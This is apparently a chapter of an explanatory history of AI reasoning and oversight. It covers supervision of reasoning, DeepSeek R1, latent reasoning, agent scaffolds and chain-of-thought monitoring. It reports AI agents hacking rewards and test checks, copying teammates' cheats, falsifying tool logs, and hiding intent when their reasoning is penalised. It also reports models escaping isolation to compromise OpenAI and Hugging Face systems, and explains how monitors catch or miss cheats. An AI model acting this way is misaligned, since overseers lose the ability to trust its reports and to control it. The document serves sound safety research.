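In the 2023 experiments, models reasoned in steps because researchers prompted them to or used a program to split up the question. Developers were already starting to train this behavior into the weights. They had to decide whether to reward the steps or only the result, and their choice affected how well the models performed and how much an overseer could learn from the written reasoning.

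### Rewarding the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters find a mistake in the written steps. They were more interested in trace error from a safety perspective, because checking the answer doesn't catch it.

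For their purest form of outcome supervision, the researchers first prompted the model with five solved examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and they trained it on the ones that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer. Final-answer error was almost the same, 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with imitation, although imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human labelling per question and outcome supervision needed only a few. But imitation had a lower trace error, 11.4% compared with 19.8%.

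In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on outcomes, which was rewarded for its final answer regardless of its reasoning, multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. But it justified the second multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

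Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, networks that learn to score another network's work. An outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. A process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Its training data came from human raters, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 labelled steps. The researchers used the reward models to choose among the 96 solutions, and in some cases also to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

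| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
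| Imitation, then reinforcement by the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Once a model had learned from human solutions, labels on individual steps added little. The outcome reward model was never trained on such labels, yet its scores agreed with them 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. The researchers suspected that recognizing a good step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warned against expecting the same result in other fields, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An assistant that manipulates its users, for example, may get better ratings for it. The trace error rates are also noisy. The lowest is 3.4%, but it falls to 0% if both raters had to report the mistake and rises to 6.8% if only one did.

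Uesato and colleagues gave a more exact version of Ought's argument for process supervision. If developers reward an assistant for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations, the assistant can earn more by steering the user toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own, the reward for an action doesn't depend on how it later changes the user's preferences, so training doesn't encourage the steering. But the raters have to understand the work. Judging each decision in a computer chip's layout, for example, takes detailed expertise that isn't needed to measure the finished chip's power consumption and area.

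The DeepMind researchers also cautioned that written steps may not represent the model's internal reasoning. Their low trace errors show that the written arithmetic was usually right, but not whether it produced the answer.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers made a similar comparison on MATH, a set of much harder problems. They used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, some 80 times as many as DeepMind had collected. Process supervision clearly did better than outcome supervision, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems. For a while, the safer method therefore also looked like the more competitive one.

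Process supervision proved hard to extend. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model trained directly on process reward scores can also learn to exploit errors in them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the task's outcome. These estimates score individual actions, as process supervision does, but bring back the incentives of outcome supervision.

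### Rewarding only the result

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later traced the method to a 2023 project called RLSlow. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which describes an experimental model called R1-Zero and the finished model, R1.

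DeepSeek made R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. It skipped training the model to imitate human examples, because it thought they might limit what the model could discover. A short prompt instructed the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a reward if the result was right. The model received an equal reward for putting the markers in the right places. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

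Training then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that all 16 attempts use the markers correctly and four reach the right answer. Those four each get an advantage of about +1.7, so training makes their text more likely. The other 12 each get about −0.6, so their text becomes less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless sentence in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training needs many attempts to favor the sentences that tend to help.

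Over 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began to check its results, go back and try other approaches. In one attempt, after squaring both sides of an equation twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and returned to the original equation to reconsider each step.

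R1-Zero corrected its own answers within a single chain of thought, without the repeated prompts used by the script Herd described in 2023. Through training, the model had learned to do much of what had previously required a scaffold, but it still wrote out its reasoning as text.

The model may not have discovered all of this for itself. DeepSeek acknowledged that the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen plenty of reasoning. As a check, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math, a 7-billion-weight model released in August 2024, before o1. It then scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned in the usual way. The training evidently works without examples from earlier reasoning models, though the gain was much smaller for this model.

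The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 9.3%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, because its attempts were independent, while R1's later steps could build on its earlier ones. On a wider set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

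These results went against the 2022 prediction that readable reasoning would reduce capability too much. At the start of 2025, some of the world's strongest models reasoned at length in text. But the results did not confirm Ought's hopes, because nobody had designed or checked the steps. The text had also become expensive, and a developer who could get the same answers with fewer of those 8,793 tokens would save money on every question.

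### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Third, once a learned model sets the rewards, the model being trained learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefits in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

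DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. The model broke its answer into parts, and a second network, called a value model, estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, so DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train well enough to improve the search from one round to the next.

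DeepSeek wrote that its failures did not prove these methods could not work. Still, the failures fit the prediction by the commenter on Lanham's post that components people understand would help for a while and then do worse than a larger system trained end to end. An overseer can see in an explicit search tree which branches the system considered and how it scored them. R1 can also consider and reject alternatives, but it does so in whatever order and words have helped it reach right answers.

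### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek wanted a product people would enjoy using, so it changed the reasoning in several ways.

To train R1, DeepSeek took some of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people rewrite the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another language model rewrote more examples to match, and DeepSeek trained the new model to imitate them. R1 therefore tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. The reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered the model's measured performance, and so its competitiveness. The first round of imitation had a larger effect, lowering the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%,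 which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Later training raised the score above 77.9%.

DeepSeek also used a helpfulness reward, which it based only on the final answer to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Its safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, so the model could get a higher reward by keeping harmful-looking content out of its reasoning.

DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's lifelike style mostly reflected the company's own engineering and might make users trust the model more than they should. The tone of a sentence like "Hmm, let me break this down" is little evidence of how the network solved the problem. The calculations that follow may still matter, since R1 needs thousands of tokens to do well on hard problems.

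### OpenAI leaves the reasoning alone

OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the company designed the preview version this way to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

DeepSeek's results show how valuable distillation can be. A 32-billion-weight model that it trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with R1, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial motive to hide the reasoning, whatever it believed about safety. However, Pachocki, who had a stake in the decision, said two years later that OpenAI had given monitoring priority throughout.

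Because a company is responsible for what its product shows people, displaying a model's reasoning gives the developer a reason to train unsafe content out of it. In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 without the company's separate filter averaged 89.7 out of 100 with its chain of thought hidden and 85.9 with it included. Hiding the reasoning can protect it from that training and still lets the developer read it internally, but outsiders then have to rely on the developer's account of what it contains.

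Pachocki's argument for leaving the chain of thought unsupervised is that if developers reward only the outcome, nothing in training directly encourages the model to keep bad aims out of its written reasoning. For example, the programming model described earlier, which writes code to recognize its tests instead of solving the problem, could first reason "I'll fake the results for these tests" or "I'll handle these cases directly". Under outcome supervision, the reward r(y) depends only on the finished code y. Both chains end in the same code, so they earn the same reward and training does not favor the vaguer wording.

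Suppose the developer also penalizes suspicious reasoning, making the reward r(y) − p(z). The model could raise its reward by not cheating, but only if its honest code is good enough to pass. It could also raise its reward by describing the same cheat in vaguer words. Lanham warned in 2022 about this risk of training on ratings of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such a penalty made models hide their intent without stopping most of the misbehavior.

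This reverses Ought's advice. Ought wanted people to supervise the process because supervising outcomes encourages systems to game them. OpenAI accepts that risk and supervises outcomes. It leaves the reasoning unsupervised so that the reasoning stays informative, and hopes to see any gaming there. The two positions make sense for different systems. In Ought's systems, each model call had a narrow job that a person could judge without knowing the final result. A reasoning model works through the whole question in one continuous text, and rewarding steps that look good can change what it writes without changing what it does.

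OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that reasoning from a model trained to reason differs from reasoning produced by prompting. When someone asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, the steps are part of its reply, so its training to be helpful and inoffensive applies to them. A reasoning model learns that it can write anything in its chain of thought without being penalized, and training selects the chains that most help it reach a good answer. If so, the 2023 tests of prompted models may have been too pessimistic about trained ones. Reinforcement learning would then have done some of what Lanham hoped to achieve with shallower networks and adversarial training, by making the answer depend on the text.

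But a model with no incentive to hide something doesn't necessarily have an incentive to write it down. The faulty sentence about Tyrion's masks came from a model that had no incentive to mislead anyone or to make sense. A model can also leave out an aim that it can act on without the chain of thought. Pachocki accepts this, and claims only that monitoring may cover the extra ability that comes from reasoning in text.

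Indirect incentives can also remain when nobody scores the reasoning, and OpenAI lists several. A limit on length or time encourages the model to reason less in writing. A model may reach high-reward answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to lead to bad ones, so a topic can disappear from the text without anyone having penalized it. The text may also drift because reinforcement learning makes many small random changes to the weights. The rule against scoring reasoning is hard to keep as models spend more of their time using tools and writing to people and other AIs, since developers have to supervise many of those messages.

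### Answers without the steps

Leaving a model's written reasoning alone does not ensure that the model will keep needing it. In 2023, Christiano suggested training models to do without their written steps. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called slow, deliberate thought System 2 and fast, automatic thought System 1.

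One of the procedures they used, Branch-Solve-Merge, has a model evaluate a piece of writing in parts. Suppose the task is to decide which of two chatbot replies is better:

1. The model lists what matters for this question, such as accuracy, clarity and tone.
2. In separate calls, it scores the replies on each of these.
3. It combines the scores into a verdict.

To distill a procedure like this, Yu and colleagues ran it on many unlabelled examples. For tasks with a single right answer, they ran it several times on each example and kept only the examples where the results agreed well enough, assuming that agreement indicated quality. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the final result directly from the question, without the intermediate text.

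Distillation was tested on four procedures across five tasks. It worked for Branch-Solve-Merge, for a method that removes biased opinions and irrelevant material from a question before answering, and for one that restates the question first. The distilled models did better than the original model answering directly, and sometimes better than the full procedure, while using a fraction of the procedure's computation. But distillation failed on complex mathematics that needs a chain of thought, as reported in The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*.

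The limit on sequential steps in a forward pass may explain why. A network can compute the scores for accuracy, clarity and tone in parallel because they don't depend on one another. In a long calculation, each step needs the result of the one before, and the network has a limited number of layers in which to do them. This explanation is an inference from the design of the networks, but it fits the pattern of successes and failures.

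The successful cases can improve a model's behavior while making it harder to oversee. A model that learns to ignore a user's biased opinion is behaving better, and Turpin's experiments had shown how often models fail to do this. But the full procedure produces a cleaned-up question that a person can compare with the original, while the distilled model produces only an answer. If the distilled model still defers to the user on some questions, an overseer has no intermediate text to check for signs of it.

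*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, also from 2024, removes the steps gradually. Its example is 12 × 34, with every number written backwards so that the units come first. The model first learns to write out the whole calculation. It calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds the results to get 408. Each later stage of training deletes more of the working from the examples and fine-tunes the model on what remains. By the sixth stage, the working has gone and the model must go straight from 12 × 34 to 408.

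In an ordinary chain of thought, written steps teach the model how to do the task during training and give it somewhere to keep intermediate results during use. The gradual method still uses the steps for training but removes them from the final model's output. An earlier version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the activations of a model that wrote out its steps, and so to imitate its internal states without the text. With either method, a reader can't tell from the output whether the network still computes 48 and 360 or reaches the answer another way.

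This was direct evidence for the third objection. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning, but they compared different models and had to allow for other explanations. Here researchers took a model that performed a procedure in text and trained it to perform the same procedure without the text. The evidence is narrower than the objection, though, because the researchers did this deliberately, one procedure at a time, and the method failed on the kind of long mathematical reasoning that o1 and R1 soon made important.

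Yu and colleagues expected future systems to do this continually, reserving written reasoning for tasks they could not yet do well. Monitoring might then still catch a difficult new plan, because the model would work through it in text. But as the model practiced more tasks, it would stop writing out its reasoning for them, leaving no text to monitor.

### Feeding activations back in place of words

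Models trained on these distilled procedures still had to carry them out within the forward passes that produce the answer. In December 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

With Coconut, the program feeds the model's final activation vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. The model can repeat this several times before it returns to writing words. Each repetition gives it another pass through all its layers, as a written token would, but leaves nothing a person can read.

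The vector can also carry more than a token can. Suppose that in a puzzle every wumpus is either a lorpus or a sterpus, each of which leads to further categories, and the model must work out whether a wumpus can be a brimpus. A written chain has to follow one branch at a time and backtrack if it reaches a dead end. Hao and colleagues found that a single continuous thought could represent several possible next steps at once, which let the model search branches together (breadth-first search) instead of committing early to one.

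Coconut outperformed written chain of thought on certain logic tasks that require a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation. This is evidence that reasoning in text makes a model less competitive, since the model gained from not having to put its intermediate thoughts into words. But Hao and colleagues claimed higher accuracy only on those tasks, which suit a method that can consider several options at once. Their result does not show that continuous thoughts can replace the thousands of tokens R1 writes on a competition problem.

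The method was also hard to train without text. Coconut checks only the final answer, so *SIM-CoT* (2025) added supervision for each hidden step to make training more stable. A related method, CODI, trains a model to match the activations of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. These models were thus still learning from readable reasoning how to reason without it. The models were also small. As late as February 2026, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studied Coconut and CODI in models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 4 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of R1.

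A model that passes vectors to itself can take as many steps as its developers allow without writing anything, whereas a distilled model's hidden work is limited by its number of layers. This is the main difference for safety, and it weakens Roger's 2023 argument that a model would have to write down part of any plan for a takeover. In early 2025, developers of leading models could still decline to use this technique. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was covering reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a related technique called recurrent depth. OpenAI disputed the reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

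## 2023 to 2026: what became of the agent scaffold

As developers trained models to carry out step-by-step procedures themselves, the code around the model made fewer decisions, and it no longer directs the model's thinking as AutoGPT's did. The agents in use in 2026 are still language models inside ordinary code, as Herd, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, expected in 2023, and much of what passes through that code is still readable text.

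METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes how two coding agents work in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). OpenAI's Codex runs a simple loop in which the model takes an action, such as editing a file, sees the result and chooses the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code works similarly, but its main agent can also start sub-agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both use long prompts that encourage the model to keep a to-do list.

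A 2026 agent given Herd's hairbrush task could run the search, detect that it had returned only hair salons, and try other search terms without the program prompting it to check whether the search had worked.

| Job | AutoGPT-style agent, 2023 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | The program asks a fixed series of questions | The model decides after each result |
| Planning | The program asks for sub-goals and saves them | The model keeps a written to-do list |
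| Checking and recovering | A separate prompt asks whether the step worked | Mostly a habit the model learned in training |
| Remembering | The program looks up similar passages | Text files, plus summaries of long sessions |
| Delegating | Designers assign fixed roles | The model starts sub-agents and reads their reports |

According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, which Herd quotes in *System 2 Alignment* (2025), the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and change its approach. R1-Zero learned similar habits.

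The written plan can still steer an agent, sometimes too strongly. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspected that the model was reluctant to untick items.

### Scaffold gains and model gains

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. It compared the two commercial scaffolds with its own general ones, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. Triframe is closer to Drexler's separation of roles. Before each action, one sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

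The commercial scaffolds gave no clear advantage. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so Triframe's separation of roles did not help consistently. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. However, METR's agents worked alone, and people usually check on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work.

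Changing the model made a much larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of 50 minutes, according to a review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. By November, METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Such ranges are wide, but a METR researcher replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* said they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally significant.

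Other comparisons show larger scaffold effects, especially on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly larger than chance would produce. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analyzed a leaderboard that runs 18 models under different scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of model progress. After they accounted for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model.

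Those results depend on the baseline, a general scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The specialized scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, a specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold with a self-debugging routine consistently reduced the cost of running models and improved their accuracy. Training has therefore not made every external check redundant.

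The largest gap in accuracy is on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports that Claude Opus scored 42% with a minimal scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. A poor scaffold can evidently prevent a model from using much of its ability. Once the agent has suitable tools, further improvements to the scaffold seem more likely to save money than to add ability.

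Christiano suggested in 2023 that AI would be safer if more of its ability came from the scaffold and less from the model. His suggestion is limited by the results on METR's tasks, where a more elaborate scaffold did not measurably make up for a weaker model. The savings elsewhere leave some room for his idea, since a developer might spend them on extra checks.

Keeping logs and to-do lists takes little extra work because agents already produce them. An independent reviewer is harder to justify commercially now that models do much of their own checking, so developers who want one may have to pay for it as a safety measure.

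The separation between scaffold and model may also be weakening. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, although their data cannot show whether it does. If it does, Ought's objection to joint training would apply, which is that training might change what the parts do while their names stay the same.

### Herd's revisions

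In *System 2 Alignment*, Herd called his 2023 description of scripted reviews "somewhat out of date" and assumed that developers would mostly train the model to review habitually. He still wanted a fresh copy of the model to review important actions and changes to the agent's goals or memory. He thought such reviews could work to some degree even if the chain of thought was unfaithful.

He also became more worried about memory. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd argued that agents that learn during use will pick up new beliefs and behaviors, which may change what they effectively aim for. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) extends this worry to an agent that schemes only occasionally at first but might come to scheme consistently through updates to its memory. Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about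 its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) considers an agent that thinks about its goals and finds they are not the ones its developers intended.

He did not give up on scaffolds. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026), he argued that reasoning models still manage their own thinking worse than people do, which makes their chains of thought long and inefficient. He listed both training and scaffolding among the possible remedies.

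Herd's overall forecast became more cautious. On an earlier version of his profile page, he wrote that people could probably align language model agents "even when they're more autonomous and competent than humans". By September 2026, he thought alignment would probably work until the agents were about as autonomous and competent as a person, "but then it gets really dicey". He still preferred language model agents to other kinds of advanced AI, partly because the others would not think in English.

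### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team?

Several of the 2023 designs relied on agents to check one another, and critics replied that an organization can do harm even if its members are good. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how teams affect reward hacking. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

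Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong value whenever that test's input appeared. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. A program usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed.

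| What a gpt-5.6-luna agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a sentence explaining how code is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These rows come from different experiments, so the gaps between them are only approximate. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

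The AI reviewer's result matters most for oversight. The reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would have prevented the later cheating.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. Warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labeled as accepted by the system, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning,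 compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

The tendency to cheat carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Text memory therefore carried little of the effect here, although one handover is a weak test of Herd's worry about agents that learn for months.

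These experiments show that testing agents separately can be badly misleading about how they behave as a team. They are weaker evidence that teamwork makes sound agents cheat, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid gave them the sentence explaining how code is accepted. The weakness was already there, and ordinary solo tests had mostly missed it. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid could not fully separate this from the effect of apparent permission. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, but Vaid gave more weight to the experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can omit the real cause.

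### Reasoning records in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around isolation controls and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models communicating through unauthorized channels. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done and why.

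Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied mainly on the messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged and on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They could reconstruct much of what happened by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but they depended heavily on the chains of thought to identify motives. They had AI agents tag the motives that 100 participants expressed when joining in. Of these participants, 97 showed an interest in how an automated scorer worked, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or something similar.

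The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were doing something nobody had authorized. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents in Vaid's experiments also faced a test they could not pass honestly and could see others cheating. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

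The chains of thought were more trustworthy than the tool logs in one respect. Agents deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning. An overseer who relies on a scaffold's logs therefore has to prevent the agent from altering them.

But the investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not edit the reasoning and rerun the model to test whether the reasoning was faithful. They could compare what the agents wrote with what the agents did, but they could have missed a motive that an agent never wrote down.

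The investigators also could not read most of the text themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze them, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

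Outside readers had to trust even more intermediaries. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 raw excerpts of reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only thirty of them in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that nobody has a good way to oversee the activity and aims of large groups of agents. The investigators learned about some of the most important events only on their last visit. Greenblatt said the work had been easier partly because the agents used natural language, and warned that future models may do nearly all their reasoning in activations.

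## 2025: reading the reasoning of trained reasoning models

The Hugging Face investigators relied on the raw chains of thought of models trained to reason, a kind of evidence that researchers had begun to test in 2025. An overseer could read thousands of words of this reasoning. Training had mainly rewarded the models' results, so it put little pressure on the reasoning to look presentable, unlike the prompted reasoning in the 2023 tests.

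A model's reasoning often contains information that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint swayed one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In 11.8%, the model mentioned the hint in neither place, so an overseer who read both would have seen no sign of it.

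### Catching a model that skipped its tests

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described reading the reasoning of an OpenAI model while it was still in training. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was the company's most advanced at the time. Its tasks were to add features to a program until the code passed all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks.

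The model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. It could make the program exit before all the tests had run, or make its code raise an error that makes the testing software skip a test. In one chain of thought, the model wrote that a full solution would be hard to write, and then, "This is unnatural but tests might pass." The early exit received a high reward.

The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating. Its prompt asked whether a "student" had edited the tests, skipped them or hardcoded part of the program to get around them. One version of this monitor saw the model's reasoning, actions and final output, while the other saw only the actions and output. A simple text search could find both shortcuts afterwards, so the researchers could work out how many each monitor had caught:

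| | Actions and output only | Reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both shortcuts together | 60% | 95% |
| Alarms that involved one of these shortcuts | 81% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed shortcuts from 40% to 5%. The last row understates both monitors' accuracy because they were watching for any kind of cheating, and alarms about other kinds are counted there as mistakes. The reasoning probably helped so much because the purpose of code is often unclear from the code alone. A program can exit for a legitimate reason, but that is much less likely when the model has just written "Let's hack".

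The monitor also found cheats that worked on only one task. In one case, the developers had accidentally left a compiled copy of the solution among the files, and the model decompiled it and copied the code. In another, the model wrote a fake version of pandas, a widely used data library, and replaced 19 other files with stubs until the tests passed. The team used the monitor's alarms to repair faulty tasks while training continued. People noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor detected them, but the monitor detected the skipped tests first.

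These results support Lanham's hope that the tools checking a model's reasoning could be simpler than the model. But they can't be much simpler, since a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, caught the two shortcuts only 12% of the time. Baker and colleagues thought it might have struggled more with the instructions and long prompts than with the task. In two of the cases GPT-4o missed, it identified the shortcut but excused it, once on the grounds that the model had also written some working code, and once on the grounds that the skipped tests covered only optional features.

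The 95% figure applies only to two cheats that were easy to define in hindsight. Nobody knows how many cheats both the monitor and a text search missed. The researchers also found that reading the reasoning worked less well against simpler tricks, such as formatting or trigger phrases that fool a learned grader. A model can pick these up in training and use them without deliberating.

### Putting the monitor into the reward

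Lanham had suggested that developers could use readable reasoning either to block bad outputs or to train the model. Baker and colleagues tried both with a less advanced model on the same kind of coding task.

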